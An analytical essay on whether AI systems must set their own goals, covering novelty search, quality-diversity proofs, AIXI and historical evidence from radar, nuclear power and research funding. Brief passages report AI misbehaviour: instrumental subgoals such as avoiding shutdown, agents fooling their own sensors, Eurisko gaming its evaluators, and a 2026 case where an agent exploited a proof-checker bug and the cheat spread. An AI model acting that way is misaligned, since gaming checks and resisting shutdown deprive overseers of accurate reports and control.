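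*Agent Spaces* (2021) raises the general objection that exploration, diversity and the final result all depend on the beliefs of whoever chose the description of behaviour. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) notes that novelty search can perform poorly when the behaviour space is vast or has dimensions unrelated to the task, and adds an ordinary objective to compensate. The 2012 paper on interactive evolution likewise reports that novelty search gets lost in unrestricted domains, and brings in a person to help steer it. A search without a target therefore still relies on human judgement, often in the choice of description.

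### Clune's two ways of making training tasks

Clune applies these ideas to the tasks a learner trains on. In his target-task approach, a program that generates training tasks is rewarded when the learner does better on a final task that people chose. His group built one such system, Generative Teaching Networks, in which one neural network generates training images and a second network, the learner, trains on them. The training process adjusts the first network according to how well the learner then recognises real handwritten digits. A person would not recognise anything in the generated images, but the learner learned four times faster from them than from real ones.

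A small network can easily learn to recognise handwritten digits. Clune's doubts are about more distant goals. If a student scores zero on an IQ test whatever it has practised, its scores can't be used to separate useful practice from useless practice. The teacher, which is the program that generates the student's tasks, then has the same sparse objective as the student.

Clune's open-ended approach has no final task. Each solved challenge can create new ones, much as gazelles created an opportunity for cheetahs, and cheetahs for the microorganisms that live inside them. Clune expects general AI to emerge eventually as the solution to one of these challenges. Nobody would have to define intelligence in advance, since people would recognise it when it appeared.

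Clune does not think rewarding novelty alone would be enough. In nature, organisms in the same niche also compete to be good at living there. He therefore favours quality-diversity algorithms, which keep the best solution of each of many kinds. These algorithms also allow what he calls goal switching, where a solution developed for one niche replaces the current best in another because it performs better there.

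His argument is strong against a teacher whose only evidence is the final score. But teachers of six-year-olds choose lessons by looking at whether the children are learning and which skills they will need later, not by measuring how each lesson affects their results in a university physics exam. The school system still keeps its long-term aims. A program could do something similar if it could measure learning, or if people told it which skills come first. So sparse and deceptive objectives are a reason not to choose each step by its effect on a distant score, but they don't show that the distant goal itself must be abandoned.

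### What the proofs about novelty, diversity and order cover

Mathematicians and computer scientists have analysed three alternatives to following the score: rewarding novelty, keeping a diverse collection, and putting training examples in a good order.

*Novelty search* (Doncieux et al., 2019) claims that in the long run the method behaves like uniform random sampling of behaviours. This would be useful, because a program can normally sample only designs, and most random designs may produce the same few dull behaviours. Sampling behaviours uniformly would give rare ones the same chance as common ones. But if a fraction $p$ of all behaviours solves the problem, finding a solution would still take $1/p$ attempts on average, which is six if one behaviour in six works and about $10^{30}$ if one in $2^{100}$ does.

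The paper checks its model against one classic experiment. Qian, Xue and Wang (2024), in *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization*, describe the result as a hypothesis. Wiegand, in *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge*, argues for a related result, that a simplified version of novelty search settles into an even covering of the space, where every possible behaviour lies close to one the search has already stored. The number of stored behaviours needed rises steeply with the number of dimensions along which behaviours can differ. If each dimension needs ten steps, a covering takes about 100 stored behaviours for two dimensions and ten billion for ten.

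Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020), in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, describe a benefit beyond uniform sampling. Novelty search favours individuals that move easily through the space of behaviours, so their offspring tend to do new things too. That may help later searches, though Clune reports that in one of his group's studies the resulting networks adapted to new tasks no faster.

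The proofs about diversity bear more directly on the question of targets. Qian and colleagues compare an ordinary evolutionary algorithm with a quality-diversity algorithm called MAP-Elites. Both make small random changes to existing solutions. The ordinary algorithm replaces the worst solution in its population whenever a new one is better. MAP-Elites sorts solutions into cells by their characteristics, and a new solution competes only with the one already in its cell.

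One of their problems is equivalent to placing 34 inspectors at airports so that they check as many different routes as possible. There are 34 airports in the east and 66 in the west, with a direct route between every eastern and every western airport, and each inspector checks all the routes at one airport. Inspectors at the 34 eastern airports would check all 34 × 66 = 2,244 routes, while inspectors at 34 of the western airports would check only 34 × 34 = 1,156.

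A search that makes small changes can get stuck on the western plan. Moving one inspector east lowers the total from 1,156 to 1,155, moving two brings it back to 1,156, and only moving three at once raises it, to 1,159. With a hundred times as many airports and inspectors, more than two hundred inspectors would have to move at once, and small random changes will almost never do that.

MAP-Elites avoids the trap by keeping the best plan for each number of inspectors. With one inspector, the best plan uses an eastern airport, because each eastern airport has 66 routes and each western one has 34. With two inspectors, it uses two eastern airports, and the pattern continues up to 34 inspectors. Plans with too few inspectors are stepping stones to the full plan, but the ordinary algorithm would discard them for their low scores.

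Qian and colleagues prove that, on a broad class of such problems with $n$ items and room for $k$ of them, MAP-Elites finds a solution worth at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best one. Its average time to do so grows no faster than $n^2(\log n+k)$. On problems built like the airport example, the ordinary algorithm needs exponential time on average to find a solution worth much more than half of the best one. They prove a similar gap for a second problem, in which the goal is to cover every required item using sets with the lowest total weight.

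The lower bound is on the average time, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary run gets stuck. The proof relies on an extremely unlikely start in which one solution is in the trap and all the others break the size limit, so that copies of the trapped solution take over the population. The chance of this start shrinks exponentially, but the time needed to escape grows even faster, so these rare runs are enough to make the average exponential. This proof wouldn't apply if someone restarted slow runs.

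People supplied much of the knowledge here too. Counting inspectors works as a description because it lets MAP-Elites imitate a well-known method that adds the best available item at each step. *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms* (2023) describes a similar, earlier proof, where a suitable two-dimensional description lets the algorithm imitate a textbook method for packing a knapsack. None of these proofs shows how to find a good description for a problem that nobody yet knows how to solve.

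Still, they count against statement 3. The algorithm optimizes one fixed objective throughout, and it succeeds because it keeps solutions that score poorly on that objective. Nobody lists those solutions beforehand, and the algorithm never chooses its own goal.

The third group of proofs concerns the order of training examples. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) studies a network that has to learn a parity. Each input is $d$ numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$. The correct answer is the product of $k$ of them, and the network has to learn which $k$.

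If the inputs are random, no single number reveals anything about the answer, because flipping any one of the other relevant numbers reverses it. Inputs that are mostly $+1$ are easier. Suppose each number has an average value of $m$, where $m=0$ means an even mix and $m=0.8$ means that nine in ten are $+1$. The covariance between a relevant number and the answer is then

$$m^{k-1}-m^{k+1}.$$

The signal is zero for an irrelevant number. For a relevant number, it is about 0.12 when $k=6$ and $m=0.8$, and zero when $m=0$. A network trained on the easy inputs first can therefore learn which numbers matter before it is trained on the hard ones.

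Abbe and colleagues prove that if easy inputs are rare enough in the data, a network trained on them first needs a number of steps roughly proportional to $d$, while a network of similar size trained on all the data in random order needs at least on the order of $d^2$. Ignoring constants, if $d$ is 1,000, the first needs thousands of steps and the second millions. *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (2023) had analysed curricula for the same kind of problem, but its proof covers a single large learning step, while Abbe and colleagues use ordinary learning rates.

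The assumptions are fairly restrictive. The positive result covers a two-layer network that trains one layer at a time, and the negative result covers a version of gradient descent with added noise. Ordinary methods of algebra solve parities quickly, so the difficulty is specific to this kind of learner. The proof shows that the network needs more steps without the curriculum, but doesn't rule out that it eventually learns.

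The designers order the curriculum simply by counting the minus signs in each input. At least in this case, people can put the steps in a useful order without knowing the solution and without changing the target. Research problems rarely have such an obvious measure of difficulty.

### The case that a fixed reward is enough

*Reward Is Enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) takes the opposite view to Clune's. It proposes that maximising a reward in a rich environment is enough to produce the abilities people associate with intelligence, including perception, language and social skill. One of its examples is a squirrel whose only goal is to avoid hunger. To do that well, the squirrel has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and deal with other squirrels.

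"Reward Is Enough" gives no guarantee about how much experience a learner would need, so Clune could also be right. The paper's hypothesis concerns the abilities an agent would have once it was good at earning reward, while the IQ test for bacteria is about how a learner gets started. A rich environment may let a learner progress from one stage to the other, because it offers a squirrel, for example, many easy meals before the difficult ones. The environment then acts as a curriculum, and someone who builds a simulated environment has to provide those easy meals.

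The most exact version of the fixed-reward view is AIXI, also known as universal AI. Genewein and colleagues use this idealised agent as an upper limit on machine intelligence. AIXI uses Solomonoff induction, which favours simple explanations, to infer both how its environment works and how that environment gives out reward. After each observation it updates its beliefs, then chooses the action with the highest expected reward over its planning horizon.

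A related measure of intelligence scores an agent $A$ by

$$\Upsilon(A)=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,V_\nu(A).$$

$V_\nu(A)$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\nu$, and $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes that environment. AIXI gets the highest possible score on this weighted average, though it doesn't do best in every environment.

AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore. It explores when new information is likely to increase its total reward, and stops when more information is unlikely to. The six positions show why this differs from hill climbing. Suppose an agent earns the score of its position at every step, stands at position 3, knows the first five scores and has 20 steps left. If it stays, it earns 40 points. If it walks to position 6 and finds 10 there, it earns 1 + 0 + 18 × 10 = 181. If it finds 0 and walks back, it earns 32. The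 trip is worth making if the agent assigns a probability above about 5.4% to finding 10. With only three steps left, that probability would have to be above 50%.

This agent accepts lower scores while crossing the valley, but it never stops pursuing the reward it was given. Deception traps a search that is guided by the score of the next step. An agent that can plan through several bad steps may follow the same score without getting trapped, if it has some idea of what might lie beyond them.

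On the way, the agent adopts instrumental subgoals, such as reaching position 5, which it pursues only because they help with something else. Genewein and colleagues list the usual examples for advanced AI, which include acquiring resources, saving time and avoiding shutdown. Such subgoals can be dangerous, and the AI's designers may not have expected them, but they are not self-set goals in the sense that statement 3 requires. Changing the reward is one way to tell the difference, because a self-set goal would not depend on the old reward as these subgoals do. If position 1 suddenly gave 50 points, the agent would stop trying to reach position 5.

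Genewein and colleagues discuss a "knowledge-seeking" agent that chooses whichever action it expects to reduce its uncertainty the most. It decides what to investigate, but its designers chose the goal of reducing uncertainty, so it is at grade 3. Genewein and colleagues suggest that such an agent would be less prone than a reward-seeker to fooling its own sensors, because once it understood the trick, repeating it would not reduce its uncertainty any further.

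One limit on what AIXI can settle is that the measure defines intelligence as earning rewards that the environment supplies. Someone who thinks intelligence includes choosing one's own purposes will reject that definition, and neither definition can establish whether that view is correct.

AIXI's other limit is that no program can carry out its calculations, so nobody can build it. Computable approximations improve with more computing power, but the brute-force versions need rapidly growing resources for each modest gain. Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force search fails in virtually every realistic domain, including chess. Strong chess programs rely on good estimates of which moves are worth examining.

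Practical AI therefore depends on shortcuts, and AIXI doesn't show which ones work. The best shortcut could be to give agents a strong curiosity unrelated to their assigned task. AIXI only rules out the claim that a fixed goal limits intelligence in principle, no matter how much an agent knows or how well it plans.

### New concepts and who judges them

In the arguments so far, the set of possible solutions has stayed fixed. Momennejad and Raileanu (2026), in *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, object that the usual account of stepping stones misses how people reuse ideas. An agent may store a skill and repeat it in a similar situation without breaking it into parts that it can combine in new ways. They want systems to learn a small set of reusable operations, such as comparing or checking, and rules for combining them.

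Suppose someone discovers that the 100 choices form ten independent blocks of ten, and that each block can be tested on its own. A block has $2^{10}=1,024$ settings, so testing all ten takes 10,240 attempts instead of about $10^{30}$. This gain comes from a better description of the problem, not from novelty or a better target.

Cao and Yang call the difficulty of inventing such descriptions the vocabulary gap. They set two conditions for a useful new concept $c$. Let $F$ be a family of tasks, and let $L_B(f)$ be the length of the shortest solution to task $f$ that a system can find within a search budget $B$. If it can't find any, the length counts as infinite. Let $L'_B(f)$ be the same length once the system has the new concept, and $L(c)$ the length of the concept's own definition. The concept must pay for itself across the family,

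$$L(c)+\sum_{f\in F}L'_B(f)<\sum_{f\in F}L_B(f),$$

and it must bring at least one task within reach that was out of reach before.

For example, suppose ten tasks each have a 60-symbol program containing the same 30-symbol fragment. Defining a name for the fragment takes 32 symbols, and each use of the name takes 2. Each program shrinks to 32 symbols, so the total, including the definition, falls from 600 to 32 + 320 = 352. Another task needs a 100-symbol program that contains the fragment twice, but the search can only find programs of up to 80 symbols. Using the name shortens this program to 44 symbols, which is short enough for the search to find.

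Taken literally, the conditions overlap when the family includes a task that was impossible before. The right-hand side of the inequality is then infinite, so any concept that makes every task solvable satisfies it, however long the concept's definition is. The inequality makes more sense if it covers only the tasks the system could already solve, as in the example.

Both conditions take the family of tasks as given, and people can supply it. Cao and Yang mention DreamCoder, which already works this way on a small scale. It solves programming tasks, turns recurring code fragments into named functions, and uses those functions to solve further tasks. Its designers provide the range of tasks and the test for success. Cao and Yang regard it as a limited case because it works only in formal languages, but it shows that a machine can extend its own vocabulary without choosing its own goals.

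The verifier gap, the difficulty of judging whether a new concept is worth keeping, is harder to deal with. Cao and Yang distinguish two versions. In one, the standard is clear but the results come late, as with a drug that needs years of trials. They suggest using a quick estimate in the meantime and correcting it whenever real results arrive. This takes patience and good estimates, but people can keep the goal of curing the disease.

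In the other version, nobody has a suitable standard yet, because the tasks that would show a concept's value can't be stated without the concept. For this situation, Cao and Yang want systems that revise their own criteria. This is the best argument in the theoretical literature for letting systems set their own goals.

This argument still doesn't quite show that a system must choose its own goals, because a new test can serve an old aim. Physicians came to judge treatments by blood pressure and cholesterol, measures that earlier physicians lacked, but their aim was still to keep patients alive. In Cao and Yang's own model of intelligence, a system can likewise find new subgoals and new standards of verification while pursuing a target. The target may be broad, such as a better explanation of some set of observations, in which case the system would be near the border between grades 2 and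 3.

Machines that revise their own standards can also go wrong. Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s, could revise its own rules of thumb, including those it used to judge what was worth pursuing. Some of its rules came to receive credit without doing anything useful. Cao and Yang warn that a system that can rewrite its evaluators could likewise drift from its original objectives or game its own estimates.

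Fixed tests have similar trouble when they are faulty. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures for a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Some other agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. The researchers concluded that the group could have contained the cheating if the objectors had been able to punish it or call in a human.

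## What the history of evolution, technology and science shows

Search theory shows that aiming at a target can lead a search astray, but not how often this happens outside artificial problems. Supporters of the stepping-stone argument look to history for that evidence. Stanley and Lehman, and later Clune, argue that most great inventions grew out of work on something else. Clune calls the path to them "nearly always circuitous".

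### Evolution

Clune's main example is evolution, which produced human minds without aiming at them. He says this is the only kind of approach to general AI that is certain to work, because it has already worked.

Evolution produced intelligence without aiming at it, but that doesn't rule out other routes. Flight also evolved without being a goal, and the Wright brothers later built an aeroplane because they wanted to fly. Animal breeding is a closer comparison because it relies on variation and selection, as evolution does, but people choose what to select for. Breeders who wanted cows that gave more milk got them within decades. Stanley and Lehman could fairly reply that a mind is a more ambitious target than a higher milk yield.

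Clune also concedes that natural evolution needed "unfathomable amounts of computation", and he leaves open how engineers could capture what made it work in a process that real computers can run. Most of that computation went into organisms that look irrelevant to human intelligence, such as grasses and beetles. An engineer with a target would hope to skip them. Clune would answer that nobody knows which of them were stepping stones, and history can't settle this because evolution ran only once. He quotes the biologist John Maynard Smith, who complained that scientists had only one evolving system to study. That one case is also a biased sample, because anyone who asks how minds arise must live on a planet where they did. People would be asking the question even if evolution produced minds on only one in a million planets with life.

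Evolution has a more basic problem as evidence for statement 3, that an AI must choose its own goals, because nothing in evolution chose a goal. No ancestor of ours decided to become intelligent. Natural selection always favoured whatever left more descendants, while the environments kept changing. Supporters of a fixed reward in a rich environment can therefore also cite evolution as an example.

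### Radar and the microwave oven

Clune says that anyone who wanted a microwave oven should have invested in radar, and that rewarding engineers for heating food faster would have been a mistake. The history of radar supports about half of this.

Some of the early groundwork for radar was pure science. In the 1920s the American physicists Gregory Breit and Merle Tuve sent radio pulses upwards to study the electrically charged layers of the upper atmosphere. According to Invention & Technology's *The Road To Radar*, their articles influenced radio scientists around the world, and within a few years most radar research used pulses. But detecting targets required much more. From about 1930 most of the American work had a definite purpose. The Navy's laboratory wanted a system for ships, the Army's Signal Corps wanted to detect aircraft and aim searchlights at them, and companies such as RCA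 experimented with collision warnings.

The main obstacle was that early radar used long waves, which need very large antennas and, as the Linda Hall Library explains, are too long to reflect off something as small as an aeroplane. Ordinary vacuum tubes couldn't produce shorter ones. Physicists at the University of Birmingham solved the problem with the cavity magnetron, a copper block with hollow chambers in which electrons generate microwaves. On 21 February 1940, according to the University of Edinburgh (2024), the first one produced 400 watts at a wavelength of 10 centimetres. Britain soon gave the design to the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which built radar sets around it. After the war, the American company Raytheon, which had made magnetrons for radar, used them to cook food.

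Clune is right that nobody who was trying to improve ovens in 1935 would have paid for research on detecting aircraft. But the physicists who built the magnetron were working in wartime towards a target that other people had set. The microwave oven was a by-product of that work, and someone had to notice the second use for the magnetron. The example supports statement 2, that nobody can list the stepping stones in advance. It doesn't suggest that people should stop setting targets, since work towards one target produced the stepping stone to another.

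### Nuclear power

In Clune's other example, someone a few hundred years ago wants clean energy and rewards inventors for emitting less and less carbon. Clune calls this futile, because the first effective clean energy was nuclear power, which he credits to a person (Albert Einstein) daydreaming about light beams.

Einstein's theory of relativity explains how much energy an atomic nucleus can release, but not how to release it. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann made the decisive discovery in Berlin in 1938, when they bombarded uranium with neutrons. They expected to find other heavy elements but found barium, which is much lighter, because the uranium nuclei had split. Neither chemist was looking for a source of power, so Clune's point still holds with them as the example. The US Defense Department had good reason to favour directed research, but it came to a similar view. Its study of where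 the technology in modern weapons came from, *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), considers it hardly likely that a search for new power sources would have led to the nucleus without the work of Marie Curie, Enrico Fermi and others.

Soon after the discovery of fission in 1938, governments directed the research toward specific goals, first a bomb, then an engine for submarines, then electricity. The National Academies date the first American nuclear power plants to the late 1950s, about twenty years after the discovery.

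The part of the argument about carbon is wrong. Watermills and windmills burned no fuel, and hydroelectric stations supplied cities with power decades before the first nuclear reactor. Someone who rewarded low emissions would have found these sources quite early and done reasonably well, but would never have arrived at nuclear physics.

### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

The standard examples on the other side are the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and Apollo, which put people on the Moon. The US government gave each a single target and a huge budget. Issues in Science and Technology's *John F. Kennedy’s Space Legacy and Its Lessons for Today* puts their costs at $28 billion and $151 billion, respectively, in 2010 dollars. Kennedy raised NASA's budget by 89% at once and by another 101% the following year, almost quadrupling it.

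The two projects relied on undirected research to very different degrees. The Manhattan Project began less than four years after Hahn and Strassmann's discovery and would have been unthinkable without it. Apollo depended on Newton's laws of motion, but people had done much of the more recent groundwork with a purpose in mind. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who published the basic equation of rocket flight in 1903, wanted people to travel in space. Armies later paid for large rockets to deliver bombs. Some pioneers therefore took up rocketry because of a very distant target, which counts against the view that ambitious targets only mislead.

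Both governments set their targets when the main ingredients were already within reach. This fits Clune's own view that aiming at a final task can work when the learner is close to it. A government that wanted an atomic bomb in 1900 wouldn't have known which research to fund.

Planned successes are also easy to pick out in hindsight. The Space Review argues that later attempts to repeat Kennedy's commitment never achieved as much, and that the idea that his push alone made Apollo happen is part of a myth.

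### Counting where inventions came from

Even hundreds of examples like these can't show which approach works better. Suppose 1,000 curiosity-driven projects produce ten breakthroughs, while 100 projects with a target produce five. Two thirds of the breakthroughs then come from the curiosity-driven projects, although a project with a target was five times as likely to succeed. To compare the approaches, historians would also have to count the failed projects, which rarely appear in history books.

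Project Hindsight systematically counted the new ideas that had improved military equipment. Teams of military scientists and engineers examined 20 weapon systems and other pieces of equipment, including missiles, torpedoes, a transport aircraft and a night-vision scope, and compared them with older equipment that did the same job. They looked for new ideas that explained the improvement and traced each one back to the people who had first shown that it could work. They documented 710 of these "events" and estimated that a fuller search would have found two or three times as many.

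Of these events, 61% came from work aimed at the needs of a specific system. Sherwin, who headed the study with the army colonel Raymond Isenson, classified 91% as technology and 9% as science. Only 0.3%, or about two of the 710 events, came from undirected science. The defence sector had paid for 95% of the events, although industry and other government agencies had spent $6 billion on research in the period, compared with the Defense Department's $10 billion. It isn't very surprising, though, that weapons mostly use research funded with weapons in mind.

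The study also tested, more or less by accident, whether people can list the steps to a target in advance. The developers of at least three of the systems had been wrongly assured that all the necessary science and technology already existed. For the Lance missile, one of the three, about 41% of the events took place after development had begun, compared with 60% for the Minuteman II missile. The engineers found the missing steps as they went along and still built the weapons. Statement 2 is true here because nobody could list the stepping stones in advance, but statement 3 is false because the target never changed.

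Not all of the steps came from engineers following instructions. Several systems relied on the same four bodies of scientific work: information theory, inertial guidance, rocket propulsion and transistors. Most of that research was independent of any particular weapon, but the people guiding it knew in detail what problems weapon designers faced. In a number of other cases, a scientist whose peers disagreed about an approach that later proved useful left the group and found funding elsewhere. The report therefore recommends that every field have more than one source of funding, which would help correct bad judgement about steps without changing the purpose of the research.

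Physics Today's *Scientists Assail Hindsight, Agencies Mull Broader Study* describes how scientists attacked the findings. Their best objection was that the teams looked only at work done since 1945 and took the older stock of science for granted. The final report concedes this and says it is doubtful that anyone could have invented the transistor just by looking for a smaller amplifier, without knowing quantum mechanics. Sherwin likewise says that the results don't call into question the value of undirected science over fifty years or more.

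The National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's basic research, sponsored a rival study called TRACES, published in 1968. Its researchers traced the history of five innovations, in some cases back to the 1850s: the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, the video tape recorder, magnetic ferrites (used in early computer memories) and matrix isolation (a way to study reactive molecules by trapping them in a frozen gas). They classified about 70% of the key events as "non-mission" research, done for the sake of knowledge, so both studies found that the kind of research their sponsor funded was the important kind.

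The different time limits explain only part of the gap. In TRACES, 70% of the non-mission events had already happened twenty years before the innovation, compared with 38% of the mission-oriented ones, so a study that looked back only twenty years would have missed most of the non-mission research. But it would still have found far more than 0.3%. If 70% of all events were non-mission and 30% of those fell within the last twenty years, these recent non-mission events would make up 21% of all events. Other kinds of work account for at most 30%, so non-mission research would make up at least 21 of every 51 events in that period, or about 41%. The rest of the gap must come from the choice of cases and from how each team classified the work. A missile improves on an earlier missile, while the first electron microscope had no such predecessor. Non-mission research may matter most for the first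 version of a technology and mission-oriented research for later versions, but five innovations are too few to establish that.

Both studies began with successes and worked backwards, so neither reveals how much research of either kind led nowhere.

### Following the money forwards

Economists have since worked in the other direction, from research grants to their results. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) linked 153,076 grants awarded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1980 and 2005 to 315,982 life-science patents. It linked a patent to a grant when the patent cited an article that acknowledged the grant.

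Simply comparing fields that received more NIH money with fields that received less would be misleading, because the NIH may give more to fields that are about to advance quickly anyway. Azoulay and colleagues therefore used an oddity in its rules. Committees organised by scientific subject rank the applications, and institutes organised by disease pay for them in order of rank until the money runs out. Near the cut-off, the choice of which applications to fund is close to random. In their worked example, two areas of cancer research would each be expected to receive $5 million from applications near the cut-off, but one gets $4 million and the other $6 million, although the applications are equally good. Comparing such areas shows the effect of the extra money.

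An extra $10 million of NIH funding for a research area led to 2.7 more patents by private companies. Half of the patents that resulted from NIH funding were for diseases other than the one the money was meant for. This is probably the best numerical evidence that the uses of research are hard to foresee, and it comes from institutes that each had a mission set by people. An institute that judged its grants only by progress on its own disease would have overlooked half of the resulting patents, even though its grants helped produce them. Patents are also a poor measure of cures, since fewer than 1% of those held by companies related to an approved drug.

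*The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research*, by Li, Azoulay and Sampat, bears more directly on whether it matters who sets the goal. The study sorted 365,380 NIH grants in several ways and compared how often companies' patents cited the resulting research. They cited research from 35% of the grants aimed at a disease and 30% of the others. The study also compared research that the NIH had requested, usually on a particular disease or problem, with research that scientists had proposed themselves. Both led to similar numbers of patents, but the requested research had slightly more links to approved drugs. These are correlations, and the groups may have differed in other ways. But if useful discoveries required researchers to choose their own goals, these comparisons would probably show some sign of it.

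### Scientists who may change course

The best historical evidence for letting researchers choose their own goals is about outstanding work, not the average grant. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, was almost certain to fail. Capecchi put nearly all his effort into the third. When he applied for renewal four years later, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." The work won him a share of the 2007 Nobel Prize.

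Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso tell this story in *Incentives and Creativity* (2009) and then ask whether it is typical. They studied 73 biologists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private research funder, appointed between 1993 and 1995. The institute funds "people, not projects" for about five years at a time, encourages them to drop ideas that aren't working, and reviews them leniently the first time. A typical NIH grant pays for a specified project for three to five years, and renewal depends on results. The economists compared the Hughes scientists with 393 others who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers but relied mainly on ordinary grants. They removed people without a good match in the other group, leaving 69 Hughes scientists and 348 prize winners, and gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the Hughes scientists.

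The Hughes appointment raised the number of papers scientists published by 39% and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. They also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before. Their topics changed more and were newer. The Hughes scientists performed about as well as the comparison group for the first three years and did better only after four or five, so a funder who judged them after two years would have concluded that freedom made no difference.

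It is hard to say how much of this is due to freedom. The Hughes scientists also had more money, longer contracts and better feedback, and per dollar they published no more papers than the others. The selection panel may have recognised people who were about to do something bold anyway. Still, people who take bigger risks should have both more hits and more flops, and that combination is harder to explain by talent alone.

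The Hughes programme is at grade 3 of the four grades of goal autonomy. The funder sets a standard, roughly to push back the boundaries of knowledge, and the scientists choose goals that meet it. The funder can also stop paying, and it ended about 15% of appointments after the first term and 28% of the remainder after the second. So the study supports moving from grade 2 to grade 3, at least for exceptional people, but provides no evidence for grade 4. It also does not show that grade 3 is necessary, because the prize winners on ordinary grants wrote highly cited papers too, and Capecchi made his discovery with NIH money.

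### From scientists to machines

In all of these examples, the people had the freedom. An AI company could apply the lesson by letting its human researchers choose what its systems work on, and the historical evidence would support that at least as well as it would support letting the systems choose.

A defender of statement 3 might answer that whoever is closest to the work should choose the problems. Capecchi knew more about his experiments than the reviewers did, and by the same reasoning, an AI that one day knows more about a field than anyone else should choose its own problems. This is a fair argument, but it assumes that the AI has good judgement about problems as well as knowledge. The Hughes panel could judge each scientist from years of published work. The argument also supports only the claim that letting the AI choose would help, while statement 3 is the claim that it is necessary.

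Another possible answer is that progress depends on variety, which a single human target would destroy. History does suggest that variety helps: the microwave oven needed radar, and radar drew on studies of the upper atmosphere. But that variety came from many people with different aims. A company with a thousand copies of an AI could give each one a different target and tell some of them to investigate anything odd. People might not choose a good enough set of targets, but they did choose the aims in all of these historical cases except evolution.

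Clune also argues from the history of AI. In the early decades, programmers tried to write computer vision systems by hand. Later they hand-designed only the detectors for edges and textures, and an algorithm learned how to combine them. From around 2012, neural networks learned the whole process from examples and did better. Clune expects learning to replace hand design of AI systems too, and by 2019 an automatic search had already produced the best network for ImageNet, a standard photograph-recognition test. This is a good reason to expect machines to find better steps than people do. Throughout that history, though, people picked the photographs, wrote the labels and decided what counted as a correct answer.

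## Experiments on search without a target

A programmer can run the same search program twice and change only what it rewards, whereas nobody can rerun the history of radar with a different goal. Experiments of this kind, published between 2008 and 2011, gave the stepping-stone argument its first experimental support. Their neural networks had at most a few hundred connections, but researchers were still building on the work in 2026.

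### How novelty search works

Novelty search is an evolutionary algorithm. It keeps a population of candidate solutions, copies some of them with small random changes, and repeats. An ordinary algorithm of this type copies the candidates that come closest to a target. Novelty search copies the ones that do something new. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, set out the steps:

1. People choose a behaviour description, a few numbers that summarise what a candidate did. For a robot in a maze, these could be the coordinates of the place where it stopped.
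2. The program runs each candidate and records its description.
3. It compares this description with those of the current population and of an archive, which holds earlier candidates that were unusual in their day.
4. It gives the candidate $x$ a novelty score, the average distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$:

$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

5. The candidates with the highest scores reproduce, and any candidate above a fixed threshold also enters the archive.

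Suppose $k=3$. A robot that stops 1, 2 and 3 steps away from the three nearest earlier stopping places scores 2, while one that stops 20, 25 and 30 steps away scores 25, so it reproduces, even if it is further from the exit. The archive keeps the search from returning repeatedly to the same places, because a place that was new a thousand robots ago no longer earns a high score.

Lehman and Stanley's candidates were neural networks that controlled robots. An algorithm called NEAT evolved them, starting with very small networks and gradually adding neurons and connections. The search therefore tends to reach simple behaviours before complicated ones.

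### Mazes and a walking robot

In the maze experiments, Lehman and Stanley compared three ways of deciding which networks reproduce: how close the robot finished to the goal, how new its final position was, and chance. Everything else stayed the same. In a second experiment, a simulated two-legged robot had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could.

| Test | Rewarding progress | Rewarding novelty | Choosing at random |
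|---|---|---|---|
| Easier maze, runs that solved it | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard maze, runs that solved it | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard maze with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | – |
| Walking robot, average distance over 50 runs | 2.88 m | 4.04 m | – |

The hard maze has dead ends that lead close to the goal. Robots rewarded for closeness gathered in them, and that reward worked no better than chance. Even in the easier maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 candidates, compared with about 56,000 with the closeness reward.

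Lehman and Stanley chose the maze because its score was deceptive, so it can't show how common such scores are. Walking is a better test of that because nobody designed the task to be deceptive. The robot could sense only whether each foot touched the ground. More than 40% of the runs that rewarded distance converged on robots that took fewer than four steps, while 80% of the novelty runs produced a rhythmic gait. The best walker from novelty search covered 13.7 metres, compared with 6.8 metres for the best from the runs that rewarded distance.

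When the maze's outer walls were missing, novelty search solved it in 5% of runs, and its lead over the ordinary method was small enough to be due to chance. Robots that could leave the maze could keep doing something new by wandering off in slightly different directions, without learning anything about corridors. Research is also unbounded, so a chemist can make new molecules for a lifetime without getting closer to a drug.

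Novelty search also depends on the behaviour description. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, robots in different parts of the maze counted as the same, and novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. When they recorded 200 positions along each robot's route instead of only the last one, the search was about as fast as before. So people don't need to find the perfect description, but they do need one that distinguishes behaviours that can lead to a solution from those that can't.

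People also kept a target. They wanted a robot to reach one particular spot, checked whether each candidate had reached it, and stopped the search when one did. Four of the robot's sensors indicated the direction of the goal. The system as a whole is therefore at grade 2 of goal autonomy, where people set the target and the machine finds the steps.

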